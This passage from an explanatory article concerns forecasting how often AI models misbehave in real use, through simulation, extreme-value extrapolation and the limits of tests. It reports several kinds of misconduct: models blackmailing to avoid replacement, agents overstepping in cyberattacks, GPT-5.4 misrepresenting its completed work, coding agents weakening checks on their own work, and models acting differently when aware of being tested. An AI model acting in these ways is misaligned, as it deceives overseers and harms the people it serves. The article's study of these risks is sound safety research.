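In the main statistical test, the simulation did not beat that simple assumption overall. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. The simulation did better when compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Where rates of disallowed content changed by at least the same factor, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases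 and the usual tests in 7. Even when predicted and observed rates agree, both could be wrong, because the same graders produced both and could have missed the same misbehaviour twice.

The simulation kept awareness of being tested close to its level in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as evaluations. Most of the largest errors came instead from technical differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

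Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and outside services. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside OpenAI and had a second model imitate the responses of the agents' tools. When the second model could consult the original run, the matching code, and past tool responses, another model trying to pick out the real run was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When GPT-5.4 was rerun on its own past work, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original runs. These results suggest that the simulation is realistic, but a forecast for a new agent also depends on its users giving it similar work.

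Outsiders can attempt something similar with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

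Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from smaller samples. Their four-step method relies on the fact that a model may refuse a request once but comply if asked the same thing a thousand times.

1. For each test query, estimate *p*, the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. This may require many responses to the same query.
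2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample increase as the sample grows. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, suppose the tenth-riskiest has a *p* of 0.01% and the riskiest 0.1%. Then −ln *p* is 9.21 for the tenth-riskiest and 6.91 for the riskiest, which is a quarter lower. If the straight line holds, the riskiest query's −ln *p* falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

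| Queries | −ln *p* for the riskiest | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 0.1% would count as accurate for any true value from 0.01% to 1%. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample.

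They also tested power-seeking and similar choices, where the average error was only five percentage points. But these were multiple-choice questions, which are very different from an agent working for hours. In every experiment, the test queries also came from the same source as the later ones, and their numbers differed by at most a factor of a thousand. The method addresses the problem of scale, but it can't account for users who bring new kinds of tasks.

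*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, estimates how often a small model fails on one fixed prompt. They blended the model with a less safe variant, measured the failure rate in blends where failures were common, and extrapolated to the original model. This needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. The method could suit an operator worried about one known dangerous situation, provided that a less safe variant exists and the trend across blends extends to the original model.

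### Why tests can err in either direction

Tests can exaggerate the risk in ordinary use because their designers are looking for misbehaviour. For the blackmail study, Anthropic repeatedly revised its prompts to make two of its models more likely to misbehave, and wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to avoid replacement. When it removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Fortune (2025) quotes the view that real deployments "typically offer much more nuanced alternatives". Anthropic says its aim in a later set of tests is to find out what models might do when given the opportunity, not how likely the opportunity is. Such tests provide the formula with the incident rate in one situation, but not with that situation's share of use. A 96% blackmail rate in a situation that arises once in ten million runs would add only about 0.1 incidents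 per million runs.

Critics have also suggested that the self-preservation in that study depended on a single line of the system prompt. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes one of them and a reply that many real prompts will be badly written too. The line makes the 96% a poor estimate of the rate under other prompts, but an operator could write something similar by accident.

Awareness of being tested can also exaggerate the risk. A model that assumes nobody can be hurt may take actions it would avoid in real life. Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation might suggest this. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models misbehave partly to give researchers what they seem to want. In one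 experiment, strengthening features related to sycophancy raised a model's evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming.

But tests also miss situations that arise in ordinary use. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* points out that passing a test shows only that a model is one of a group of possible models that behave alike on that test, some of which may behave differently in use.

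Untested situations can cause more incidents than tested ones, even if they are rare. If 0.1% of the hypothetical agent's runs fall into situations that nobody tested, those 1,000 runs per million could add anywhere from zero to 1,000 incidents to the 60 expected from the rest. A tester can narrow that range by sampling real work and checking how much of it is unlike any of the tests.

### "Unlikely in ordinary use"

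After the summer's incidents, Anthropic said the misbehaviour was "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It added that its products have safeguards the tests lacked. AISI found "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", but said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

For severe attacks, the published evidence from real use is compatible with both statements. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced no real alert at the highest severity level, and Anthropic's wider search adds little because it covered mainly tests and training runs. Milder misconduct is fairly common. GPT-5.4 misrepresented its completed work in about 1 in 390 of the ChatGPT responses that Williams and colleagues examined, and coding agents weakened checks on their own work in about 2% of public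 sessions. These acts rule out the broader idea that models misbehave only in tests, but they don't refute Anthropic's claim because they are much less serious than breaking into a company.

A single confirmed attack by a released agent doing ordinary work would refute the claim that such attacks never happen, but not the claim that they are unlikely. To make the second claim testable, a developer would have to give a number, such as fewer than one attack per ten million customer runs. By the rule of three, supporting that number with 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent runs with no detected attack, or 60 million if the monitor caught only half of all attacks. Five attacks in ten million runs would be strong evidence against it, since a true rate of one per ten million would produce at least that many in fewer than one in 250 such samples. The claim would also be weaker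 if real work turned out to include many impossible tasks with open internet access, or if agents often overstepped when researchers replayed customers' own jobs.

The developer would also have to define "ordinary use" in advance, or it could dismiss each new incident as unusual. Anthropic's wording already excludes security firms that use agents to attack clients' systems with permission. For those firms, the cybersecurity tests are probably a better guide than the record of everyday use.
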